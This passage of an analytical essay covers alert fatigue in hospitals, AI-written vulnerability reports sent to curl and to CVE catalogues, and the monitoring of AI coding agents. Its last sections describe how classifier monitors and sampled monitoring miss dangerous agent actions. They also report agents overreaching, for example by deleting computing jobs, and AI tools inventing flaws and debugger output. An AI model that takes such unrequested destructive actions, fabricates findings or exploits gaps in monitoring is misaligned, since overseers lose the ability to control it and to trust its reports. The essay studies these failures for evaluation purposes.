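A larger study at the same hospital makes the second explanation more plausible. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that 100 patients set off 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were critical. The typical response took 10.4 minutes, but nurses reached the critical alarms in about a minute. Fifty critical alarms are too few to rule out an occasional disaster. Still, these nurses evidently did not ignore alarms at random, whereas the students in the probability-matching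 experiments seemed to.

Emergency departments in Sweden show an even weaker effect. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 monitor alarms from three hospitals, two of which averaged one every 30 seconds. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm, and 128 extra alarms an hour added only one second. The median for low-severity alarms was 132 seconds. Fewer than five extra alarms an hour added a second to that, so a very noisy hour might add 25 seconds. However, confirming an alarm may mean only pressing a button, which people can learn to do quickly without looking at the patient.

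The nurse's situation carries over to AI, since it shouldn't make much difference to her whether a fixed limit or a trained model produced the warnings. The numbers carry over less well, because a bedside monitor can sound 80 times in two hours, whereas a sepsis alert may reach a given nurse a few times a shift. A nurse also learns what sets off a monitor falsely, such as a child kicking a sensor loose, and may find an AI model's mistakes much harder to recognise. If so, she is less able to limit her slow responses to warnings that can safely wait.

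### An AI alert that staff answered

Researchers at Johns Hopkins have looked for the same effect with the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), an AI system that also predicts sepsis from medical records. When TREWS raises an alert, a doctor or other senior clinician can open the alert, see the reasons for it and record whether the patient has sepsis. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, tracked the system across 469,419 visits to five hospitals over two years.

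Clinicians were less likely to assess an alert promptly if there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours. This fits either form of alert fatigue, since days with many alerts are also likely to have many sick patients. But clinicians who had recently dealt with an alert were about 22 percent more likely to assess the next one promptly, which is the opposite of what simple desensitisation would cause. Perhaps clinicians learned from using TREWS that its alerts were worth opening, or perhaps some clinicians are more inclined to open alerts in general.

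The TREWS alerts were better than most. The system flagged 6.7 percent of visits and caught 82 percent of sepsis cases, and about a quarter of the patients it flagged had sepsis by the researchers' criteria. That share is near the top of the range for the Epic model, which missed 40 percent of cases at that level, although the hospitals and the definitions of sepsis differed. Clinicians assessed 89 percent of TREWS alerts, compared with the 6 to 45 percent that Henry and colleagues cite for earlier systems, and they agreed with 38 percent of those they assessed.

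They also rejected 29 percent of the assessed alerts on patients whom the researchers later classified as having sepsis, though some of these patients may not yet have been ill when the clinician looked. Clinicians rejected true alerts more often in the evening and at night, when emergency departments are busiest. Henry and colleagues suggest that under pressure, dismissing an alert may seem quicker than working through it. Based on the chemical plant experiments, we would expect this of people with too many tasks, but time of day is only a rough measure of workload.

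Patients seem to have benefited. When a clinician confirmed an alert within three hours, the first antibiotic order came 1.85 hours sooner than when clinicians dismissed the alert or never assessed it. In a 2022 companion study, Roy Adams and colleagues found that mortality among sepsis patients was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. An effect that large would justify many false alarms.

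But nobody assigned patients at random to have their alerts confirmed. Clinicians were quicker to confirm sepsis in patients with typical symptoms, and more likely to dismiss alerts about patients who were severely ill in other ways. The group with dismissed alerts may therefore have included more patients who were likely to die regardless of the alert. The researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, but could only use what was in the medical records. Wards with time to confirm alerts quickly probably also had time to look after patients well. Suchi Saria, a senior member of the team, founded a company that sells this kind of system, which is another reason to want a randomised trial.

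### Breast screening with fewer readings

The strongest evidence that an AI advisor can save attention and also find more disease comes from a breast screening trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening X-ray. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to a system in which AI first scored each X-ray. The score determined whether one or two radiologists read the X-ray, and the AI also marked suspicious areas.

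*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports the trial's results. Radiologists made 44.2 percent fewer readings in the AI group, yet they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading. Among the first 80,033 women, 1.5 percent of each group had a false alarm, meaning they had to return for further tests that found no cancer.

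The remaining worry was that radiologists doing fewer readings would miss dangerous cancers, which would then appear before the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results, with 1.55 such interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its goal of showing that the AI group did not do appreciably worse. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it.

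The trial doesn't show how much the extra detection helps patients. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 were diagnosed between screenings. Some of the remaining extra cancers may be slow-growing ones that were useful to catch early, and some may be cancers that would never have caused harm. MASAI did not measure unnecessary diagnoses or deaths from breast cancer.

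The results differ from those for the brain scans because MASAI used AI to replace a human reading, while the teleradiology programme added AI to the existing one. Every brain scan still got a full human reading, and some readings took longer. In MASAI, about half of the readings under the old system were second opinions on X-rays that were nearly all normal, and the AI recognised normal X-rays well enough for radiologists to skip the second reading. A hospital with only one reader per scan, or one nurse per group of patients, has no second check to remove.

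### The patients nobody was looking at

Attention misallocation harms patients other than the one being attended to, and hardly any studies have measured that harm. The Epic validations measured whether the patients scored by the model developed sepsis. Del Gaizo and colleagues timed the flagged scan but not the wait for the scan behind it in the queue. In the nurse study, the slow response was to the same child who had set off the earlier alarms, so the study does not show how nurses responded to children in other rooms. Even MASAI, which freed a great deal of radiologists' time, does not establish whether that time went to other patients.

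Reviews of this research have the same gap. AHRQ, the US agency behind the alert fatigue primer, searched for studies of sepsis alert systems published between 2018 and 2023 and looked for effects on the speed of diagnosis and treatment, length of stay, deaths, use by staff and costs. These are sensible outcomes for judging a sepsis alert, but none of them would show a delay in pain relief for a patient with a broken hip.

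Such harm would be difficult to detect. If false alerts took ten minutes from each of a nurse's shifts, the lost time would be spread over several patients, most of whom would come to no harm, and a study would need a very large number of patients to find the few who did. A study could more realistically measure waiting times than deaths. A hospital that runs a sepsis model silently, as the Boston hospitals did, already has a record of when each alert would have appeared. It could switch on the alerts one ward at a time, in random order, and compare how long patients *without* an alert waited for medicines and for staff to answer their call bells before and after the change.

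## Records from software security teams

Software security teams are a better source of evidence than hospitals in one respect, because someone has to judge every report of a security flaw and some projects publish those judgments. The fullest public record is probably that of curl, the file-transfer program that Daniel Stenberg leads. The same small team read AI reports of invented flaws and, later, a much larger number of AI reports that were mostly accurate.

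### Invented flaws

In April 2019, curl started a bug bounty, which paid people who reported real security flaws. In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* (2024), Stenberg counted 415 reports so far. Of these, 64 described security flaws and 77 mostly described ordinary bugs. The other two-thirds described neither. They had wasted little time because the team could usually spot a bad report at once, but language models were now making bad reports look good.

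Stenberg's main example is a report submitted on 28 December 2023. A user with a decent reputation on HackerOne, the website that handled curl's reports, claimed that curl could write past the end of a block of memory and proposed a fix. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes and found nothing wrong. He asked where the error was, received a series of invented answers, and closed the report that afternoon. Because an invented flaw has no faulty line to find, a conscientious reader has to decide when to stop looking.

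In a more elaborate report from May 2025, *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*, the user evilginx (2025) claimed that a malicious server could corrupt curl's memory by sending two streams of data that each depended on the other. The table shows the work each part of the report requires from a reviewer, and what Stenberg says about that part in the slides for his October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*.

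| Part of the report | What a reviewer has to do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The name of the function that crashes | Search the source code of curl and the libraries it uses | No such function |
| A modified server and commands to trigger the crash | Build the server, build a matching version of curl and run them together | No crash |
| A debugger's record of the crash | Repeat the session | Made up |
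| Processor contents that suggest an attacker's data overwrote memory | Compare them with a real run | Made up |

A reviewer can check in a minute whether the function named in a report exists. A missing function doesn't prove the report false, because an honest reporter can also get a name wrong, so a careful reviewer may feel obliged to continue with the remaining checks. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) quotes Stenberg's admission that he "wasted far too much time" on one report.

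Such reports were still uncommon six years into the bounty, when Stenberg had marked only 11 of 520 reports as AI slop, his term for them. By July 2025, he estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* that AI slop made up about 20 percent of that year's submissions, and that only 5 percent of submissions had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. AI slop can't explain all of that fall, because if a fifth of reports were invented and the rest were as good as before, about 12 percent would still have been real. Stenberg also complained of "human slop", equally bad reports that he often suspected came from an AI but couldn't show did.

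Reports then came in faster. In one December week, the team received nine. One described a real vulnerability, and some of the others took a long time to disprove, Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 27 December 2025. In January, the team received seven reports within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but none was a vulnerability, he wrote in his email of 16 January 2026.

Stenberg had tried several ways to discourage bad reports. According to Brockmeier, a form that asked people to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. People he banned could open a new account the next day. Public ridicule helped a little. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), he announced that the rewards would stop on 31 January, to try to reduce what he called "terror reporting".

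### Better reports and more work

The number of reports fell at first, although Stenberg wrote in an email of 12 February 2026 that invented ones were still arriving. The project had also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub but regretted the change, and Stenberg (2026) announced that it would return to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), he wrote that after the return slop was no longer a problem and the share of real vulnerabilities had recovered to its level before AI, but that reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025.

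The table collects the measures Stenberg charted in his October talk, using figures from his posts, emails and slides. The first three intervals are calculated from the number of reports in each period.

| Period | Time between reports | Invented by AI | Bugs but not vulnerabilities | Real vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2023 | about 100 hours | almost none | 19% | 15% |
| First half of 2025 | about 84 hours | about 20% | – | about 5% |
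| January 2026 | about 19 hours | 30–70% | – | 3–5% |
| April 2026 | 20 hours | almost none | about 43% | 15–16% |

The January estimate of invented reports is rough. In *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (2026), the slides for the talk that Brockmeier covered, Stenberg says the exact rate is hard to assess. The 43 percent figure is an average for most of 2026, not just April.

Better AI tools are more likely than the end of the bounty to be the main reason for the improvement. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend, and they had presumably not all ended a bounty that winter.

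The team's workload did not ease when the reports improved. At the April rate, it was receiving three or four reports of mere bugs a week, more than its weekly total for all reports in early 2025. Stenberg wrote in an email on 18 May 2026 that 18 reports had arrived on one Thursday that month, as many as in two months two years earlier. He explained in *The pressure* (2026) that for each valid report, the team has to verify the claim, judge its importance, write a patch, find out when the flaw got into the code, write a public advisory and correspond with the reporter. In his October slides, he estimated that each issue takes hours to days and said that good reports take longer than bad ones. Several people often run the same tools, so the team also receives long, accurate accounts of flaws it already knows about.

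By June the maintainers needed a rest, and Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss* that the project would accept no vulnerability reports during July. Even emergencies would have to wait until August, unless a customer with a paid support contract reported them.

In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg later wrote that within days the team was reviewing other programmers' proposed changes, returning to neglected parts of the code and filling gaps in the documentation. This is unusually direct evidence of displacement, because the reports stopped on a known date and the neglected work resumed. However, it is one leader's account of a month in which people took holidays, and Stenberg acknowledges that the backlog of ordinary issues and proposed changes grew that month. The reports that had crowded out this work were also mostly accurate by then.

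### Accurate about the bug, wrong about the danger

Whether the flood of 2026 still counts as unreliable advice depends on what the advice was. A batch of reports that arrived in November makes this easy to see. The project had signed up for OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic uses AI to search important open-source programs for vulnerabilities. On 5 November, as Stenberg recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, an automated email disclosed 45 vulnerabilities in curl. The maintainers reached these verdicts:

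| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last finding had the matter backwards, and its recommended patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

Of the 45 reports, 41 described real bugs but only five described vulnerabilities, so reviewers had to evaluate an average of nine reports to find one vulnerability. The label matters at curl because the team handles claimed vulnerabilities before all other work, while ordinary bugs can wait. Someone also has to work out whether an attacker could exploit the bug, which is often the slow part. A wrong label therefore diverts attention, but the loss is smaller than for an invented flaw because the team still ends up with a bug it can fix.

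Not all of the 36 are clear errors. Stenberg and his colleagues had been raising their standard for minor vulnerabilities, and they now dismiss flaws that require unlikely combinations of settings. A year earlier they might have accepted some of the 36. Anthropic's email also listed 23 findings as ordinary bugs, so the scanner did distinguish bugs from vulnerabilities, but by a different standard from curl's. Human experts also have trouble making this distinction. A security engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week on curl and reported 22 issues, of which the team was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability when Stenberg wrote his email of 12 June 2026.

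Much of the overload comes from the volume of real reports, not from misallocated attention. At the April rate, more than one real vulnerability arrived each week, compared with about one every ten weeks in the first half of 2025. By November the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly all of them minor, which matched the bounty's total from 2019 to July 2025. Duplicates are harder to classify, because the second person to report a flaw is correct and, while reports were private, could not have known that someone else had already reported it.

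### Invented entries in a public catalogue

A false report sent to curl takes up only that team's time unless it gets into a public catalogue, where it can occupy people at every organisation that relies on the catalogue. The main catalogue is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, in which each known flaw gets a number. The US National Vulnerability Database adds severity scores out of 10.

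On 30 July 2026, Afek Berger of the security company JFrog reported that 54 of 55 advisories from one GitHub account were fabricated, while the other described a real bug with unverified details. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) examines six advisories about SQLite, a widely used database program, including three with severity scores above 9. Berger downloaded the SQLite versions named in the advisories, compared the code with the claims, compiled the program and ran each sample attack with a tool that detects memory errors. None of the attacks worked. Four of the advisories contained errors that a simple script could have caught. One cited line 3555 of a file with 2,706 lines, two named functions that SQLite's programmers had not yet written, and another credited a fix to a release in which the relevant file had not changed.

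Nobody had made such checks before the entries went out. Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, explains that MITRE, the non-profit organisation that issued the numbers, relies on trust, as do most bodies that number flaws in other people's software. They often lack the money or the equipment to reproduce a flaw. Only some of the invented entries had appeared on the official CVE site by then, but they kept many people busy for several days:

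- Outside security analysts investigated and emailed Richard Hipp, SQLite's creator.
- The Linux company SUSE ran many of the entries through Anthropic's model Claude, which judged them fabricated.
- Red Hat, another Linux company, gave one the maximum score of 10, then lowered it to 7.6, which is still high for a flaw that doesn't exist.
- MITRE rejected the whole batch on 31 July.

Hipp (2026), in *Fake CVEs against SQLite*, says that MITRE never contacted SQLite's developers and demands far more proof to remove an entry than to add one. Nobody seems to have counted the hours this took or the companies whose scanners raised an alarm.

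The scores create a further risk because a company that patches the highest-scoring flaws first would put a fake flaw scored 9.8 ahead of a real one scored 8. The security firm Truesec warns that the scores may be a less reliable guide to what to patch first until someone solves the problem of AI-written reports. Hipp told users they could "probably assume" that new CVEs against SQLite were fake. That was sensible advice in the last week of July, but users who keep following it could dismiss a real CVE.

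Projects can protect themselves by becoming a numbering authority for their own software, as curl has done. Hipp looked at the procedure and declined because he already had enough process to deal with.

### Checking before sending

Another remedy is to make the sender do more of the checking. Raw AI scans can produce thousands of findings, such as the 3,560 from a single program quoted in Stenberg's October slides. In the Codename MDASH pilot project, GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports, which they sent privately to six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Each project received an average of 16 or 17 reports. If there were only 2,000 raw findings, about 95 percent of them never reached a maintainer.

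A filter this strict could save maintainers a great deal of time, but whether it makes software safer depends on what share of the 99 they confirm and fix and how many real flaws it discards. Carefully rechecking a random sample of the discarded findings could provide an estimate of the second number. Filtering also takes work, so the total time saved depends on whether the sender can check a finding faster than a maintainer can.

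Curl's experience with the security company Aisle suggests AI-assisted security work can go well. Aisle's engineers used AI tools on curl for about a year, backed up the results with their own expertise, and contributed dozens of changes to the code. Their work led to 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group has found, and Stenberg has only praise for it. He doesn't say how many of their reports the curl team rejected.

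Wolf and Cochran ask in their title for fixes instead of reports, and Stenberg complains in his slides that reports rarely contain fixes. But according to the same slides, the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. Including a patch with the report would then save the smaller part of the work, unless the patch also helps the reviewer understand the flaw.

### Assessment as the bottleneck

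Filippo Valsorda, who once led the security team for the programming language Go, thinks the old obligations to people who report vulnerabilities no longer make sense. Valsorda (2026) argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that maintainers used to owe reporters a prompt answer because reporters supplied a rare insight and the secrecy needed to fix the flaw before attackers learned of it. Now anyone, including maintainers and attackers, can get the same insight from a language model. The ability to tell which findings are real is still scarce, but a stranger can't help with that because maintainers have no reason to trust the stranger's judgement. Valsorda at first thought curl's July pause went too far, but while writing the essay he found he had no argument that answering vulnerability reports was the best way to spend time protecting users.

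Valsorda adds that attackers probably have the same difficulty telling real flaws from false ones. This is the weakest part of the argument, because an attacker can try findings until one works, while a maintainer has to find every real flaw. Secrecy may still be useful for the worst flaws, which curl continues to keep private.

Casey Ellis, who helped build the reporting platform Bugcrowd, also sees assessment as the problem but draws a different conclusion. In *Needle problem?* (2026), Ellis explains that Bugcrowd and others designed their queues never to dismiss a real vulnerability. A false alarm wastes an hour, while a miss leaves the flaw in place and may drive away the researcher who found it. They therefore set a very low threshold, in signal detection terms, and had a skilled person review every plausible report. This was manageable while plausible but wrong reports were rare. Obvious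 junk still takes little time to close, but AI can now produce any number of reports that take an expert an hour to disprove.

Ellis reports figures from a conference talk by Joe Miller about Microsoft's own queue. Submissions have risen tenfold to about 10,000 a month, and an engineer needs at least an hour to establish that a reported problem doesn't exist. The share of reports with nothing to fix peaked at 42 percent and has fallen to 24 percent. At the current volume, 24 percent is 2,400 reports a month, or the full-time work of about 15 engineers. At the old volume, even the peak rate would have produced only about 420 such reports, so the advice now wastes more time even though it has become more reliable.

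Ellis still believes that maintainers should never turn away a report of a real flaw, and regards limits on AI-assisted reports as a stopgap at best. Valsorda would let maintainers leave reports unread if they can protect users better by other means. Curl's figures partly support both views. Most of the hundreds of reports it received in 2026 concerned minor problems or none, which makes a month's pause look reasonable. But one report from outside the project in September described one of the worst flaws in curl in years.

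### Looking for a flaw that got lost

No documented case has surfaced of a security team overlooking a specific serious flaw, or responding to it late, because it had too many AI reports to review. Stenberg's February slides list "Risks us rejecting real reports" among the effects of overload but give no example.

The September flaw is a counterexample. Luna Tong of Anthropic found it with OSS-Scanner, the same service whose later batch of 45 reports used the word "vulnerability" too freely. Under conditions that were hard to meet, a malicious server could have used the flaw to run its own code on a computer that was uploading a file. Tong reported it on 15 September, during the flood of reports, and the team confirmed it within hours. They brought the next release forward by two weeks and shipped the fix on 14 October.

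The worst flaws are fairly easy to pick out, which may have helped. Stenberg writes that the team could quickly assess over 90 percent of recent submissions as less than high severity, and that reporters almost never understate a problem. A subtler flaw, or one whose finder didn't see its importance, would be easier to miss.

If a tired maintainer closes a correct report, the mistake comes to light only when someone finds the flaw again. That may happen soon, since so many people run the same tools, but that person could be an attacker. Truesec has seen reported flaws rise with no matching rise in flaws that attackers are known to exploit, which is mildly reassuring. A better test would be to have fresh reviewers check a random sample of a project's rejected reports and count how many were correct.

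Curl's record does document protection that the team knowingly gave up. During a pause in July 2026, any flaw an outsider found had to wait up to a month. When Stenberg reviewed the pause in August, he knew of no harm. He wrote about whether attackers had gained an advantage: "We don't know yet, but it would surprise me." Since 26 October, the project has asked people to report minor and medium vulnerabilities in public, so that more volunteers can share the work. Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix, and says he sees no way to avoid it.

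## Records from the monitoring of AI agents

Someone may have to approve an AI agent's action before the agent takes it, or may read the record of what the agent did afterwards, usually because an AI monitor has flagged it. Needless approval requests interrupt people doing their own work, while needless flags fill the queue of reviewers whose job is to read them. Most published figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which are describing their own systems and choose which numbers to release.

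### Approving actions one at a time

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97 percent, and Anthropic said that such a high rate suggests many users click through by reflex.

The approval rate is weak evidence of that, because most requests are harmless. If 1 action in 10,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99 percent of requests, and someone who never read them would approve 100 percent. Real users, who approve 97 percent, refuse about 300 times as many requests as the perfect reviewer would, presumably because they often want something done differently. The rise from 93 to 97 percent is just as hard to interpret, because users may have become less attentive or the agent may have made fewer requests that anyone would want to refuse.

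Anthropic also points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't agree to everything it proposes. But a plan is easier to disagree with than a single command, and users may reject one just to ask for changes. The experiment in which paid testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands is better evidence of inattention, despite its artificial setting.

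Many users change their settings to avoid the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that lets commands run without asking. Such a rule can be a sensible way to save attention, since the user judges a harmless command once instead of each time it runs. But many of these rules are far broader. By Anthropic's count, 5 percent allow any command, and another 43 percent allow nearly as much in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

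Switching off the prompts goes further than desensitisation, because the user will never see the one dangerous request. The approval rate also excludes her, since it counts only the prompts that people answered. The settings don't record why people switch the prompts off. Annoyance at needless prompts is an obvious explanation, but some users may want the agent to work while they are away.

### A classifier in place of most prompts

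In auto mode, fixed rules first allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. An AI classifier checks the rest in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same information before deciding.

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' use of Claude Code. It measured misses on 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached, for example by deleting something the user had not clearly asked it to delete. The last three columns of the table show the results of those error rates over a million actions if 100 of them, or 1 in 10,000, are dangerous. That proportion is an assumption, as Anthropic has not published a base rate.

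| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | False alarms per million actions | Dangers blocked, out of 100 | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 85,000 | 93 | 0.1% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 4,000 | 83 | 2% |

The second stage removes about 81,000 false alarms and lets through ten more dangerous actions. By the standard formulas, d′ rises from about 2.9 for the first stage to 3.6 for the two together, so the extra reasoning makes the classifier better at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones. Anthropic would have done worse by only raising the first stage's threshold for blocking. At a threshold that blocked just 0.4 percent of harmless actions, the first stage would have missed roughly 41 percent of overreaching ones.

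These miss rates are rough. Seventeen percent of 52 is nine cases, and with a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The 52 cases also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any danger that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

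The PPV depends heavily on the assumed base rate. If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, 17 percent of blocks would be correct, compared with only 0.2 percent if 1 in 100,000 were. At 1 in 10,000, the classifier blocks about 49 actions for each real danger it stops. Someone who had been approving every action herself would still have far fewer requests to review, because she would otherwise see 10,000 for each dangerous one. But if all 49 blocks interrupted her, she might soon approve those by reflex too.

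Auto mode avoids most of these interruptions by telling the agent why an action was blocked and instructing it to find a safer way to proceed. A false alarm then typically leads to one retry, which takes some computing time and may produce a clumsier solution but requires none of the person's attention. The agent also doesn't tire of refusals as a person tires of prompts. Under the threshold rule, less harmful false alarms justify a lower threshold, so the designers can block actions more readily than they could if a person had to settle every case.

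This arrangement relies on the agent to accept the refusal in good faith. It also means the user may never hear about a correct block, which could have warned her that the agent had misunderstood the task.

A person takes over when the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur in about one of every 16 million sets of three actions, and 20 false alarms would take an average of 5,000 checked actions. They aren't independent, because an agent's second attempt will often resemble its first, and the classifier may wrongly block both for the same reason. Even so, a run of blocks is much more likely than a single block to mean that something is wrong, so the cases that reach a person should more often be worth that person's time.

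It is unclear how many blocks are correct in everyday use. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10 percent of sessions since mid-May included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But at the false-alarm rate measured in March, false alarms alone would produce a block in that share of sessions if each session had about 26 checked actions.

Anthropic has since made the classifier harder to fool. After two weeks of tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the miss rate on a set of deliberately hostile actions fell from 12 to 7 percent. The August article does not give a new false-alarm rate, so it doesn't show whether the classifier got better at distinguishing hostile actions from harmless ones or just blocks more of both.

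### Harm with and without manual approval

Anthropic tested whether fewer interruptions let more harm through by examining Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. An AI model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of sessions in auto mode. Auto mode also had the lower rate at every other severity level tested.

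These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they don't measure the risk of using either mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which involved serious unrequested harm. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the percentages would be 6.3 and 2.4, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic does not say what share of each mode's sessions its pipeline flagged.

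Users also chose their own mode, because auto mode was not yet the default. Those who chose auto mode may have been more experienced, or may have kept approving by hand for their riskiest work. But auto mode lets agents work for longer, which gives each session more chances to go wrong and probably biases the comparison against auto mode. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

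The comparison therefore gives some reason to think that replacing prompts with a classifier did not make users less safe, which is consistent with the tester study. It can't establish that needless prompts caused the extra harm under manual approval, because the classifier may recognise dangerous commands better than most users, even fully attentive ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

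### Reading flagged cases afterwards

OpenAI uses an AI monitor to read records, known as trajectories, of the work its coding agents do inside the company. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that the monitor had checked tens of millions of trajectories in its first five months. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, no real case reached the highest severity level, which is meant for rare and serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, which went to the company's safety and security teams.

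The moderate alerts came to roughly seven a day. Reviewing them would take one person three and a half hours a day at half an hour each, or about a full working day at an hour each. A company of OpenAI's size can easily afford to employ someone for this. If the tens of millions of trajectories numbered 30 million, only one in 30,000 produced a moderate alert, so the monitor greatly reduced the amount people had to read.

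The figures don't include the PPV. Many of the 1,000 alerts came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke bad behaviour to test the system. Such an alert shows that the monitor works, but the reviewer had no real danger to stop. The figures also don't include how many of the remaining alerts were real or how long reviewers spent on each one, so the half hour above is only a guess.

The number of incidents the monitor missed is also unknown. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and some that they hadn't. This is reassuring, but how reassuring depends on the number of employee reports, which isn't public. If there were 30, for example, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10 percent, even if the reports were a fair sample of all misbehaviour. They probably weren't, because people tend to notice conspicuous incidents,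 which should also be easy for an AI monitor to catch.

OpenAI said in March that it monitored 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic. In October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that only about 75 to 94 percent of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The two figures may both have been right, because METR counted only models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 and seven months had passed. Still, a small number of alerts is less reassuring if up to a quarter of the traffic could not be monitored.

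### Fifty cases a week at Anthropic

Anthropic monitors its internal agents in a similar way. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's assessment of the dangers from its own models, describes AI monitors that read all of some types of traffic and sample between 0.02 and 25 percent of others. A second stage filters out false positives and passes about 50 trajectories a week to researchers to read by hand.

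OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts in five months come to about 46 a week, almost the same number. This may be a coincidence, but we would also expect it if both companies set their filters partly by how much their staff can read. In that case the size of the queue is a poor measure of how much misbehaviour there is, because a monitor could send people 50 cases a week whether it missed most dangers or caught nearly all of them.

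The sampling rates matter more here than the reviewers' workload. According to the commentary, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk all took place in traffic sampled at 0.2 percent. At that rate, even a perfect monitor has a 1 in 500 chance of seeing any single dangerous action. In another incident, an agent deleted many computing jobs on a sensitive cluster, and staff found out because the jobs had disappeared. Automated monitoring covered neither the employee's use of the agent nor the agents it started. Documented misses are rare in this field, but overloaded reviewers did not cause these.

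Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has since extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Wider coverage should catch more dangers, but it will also send more cases to human reviewers unless the filter improves. If monitoring covered ten times as much traffic and the filter passed on the same share, reviewers would get 500 cases a week instead of the present 50. At half an hour each, the weekly work would rise from 25 hours to 250, or the full-time work of about six people.

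A 2026 search by Anthropic shows how much review work an AI filter can spare people. The company had found three cybersecurity incidents in transcripts of tests in which its models turned out to have internet access. Its first search missed a set of these transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff came across them in August while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this first stage flagged. The scan found the four known incidents again.

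At one minute per transcript, a person would have needed about 77 years of full-time work to read the 9.2 million flags. The first stage flagged transcripts for internet access, not harm, so most of its flags were not errors in the usual sense. But a search this broad would have been impractical if a person had to read every flag. People now depend almost entirely on the second stage, which is a weakness. Finding all four known incidents is a good sign, but four is a small sample, and no published figure gives the share of other incidents that Claude would have recognised.

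Ranking can also save reviewers' time. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method for detecting harmful requests from Claude's users. This is a different problem from detecting misbehaving agents, but it gives human reviewers the same kind of queue. After each response, Claude assesses the conversation and gives it a priority score for human review. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the method flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger AI model classified as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones.

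At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce about 10,000 false alarms, far too many for a small team to read. A ranked queue would make the load manageable if the priority scores are good. However, the test measured agreement with another AI system, so a kind of harm that both systems overlook doesn't count as a miss.

### METR's review of Anthropic's assessment

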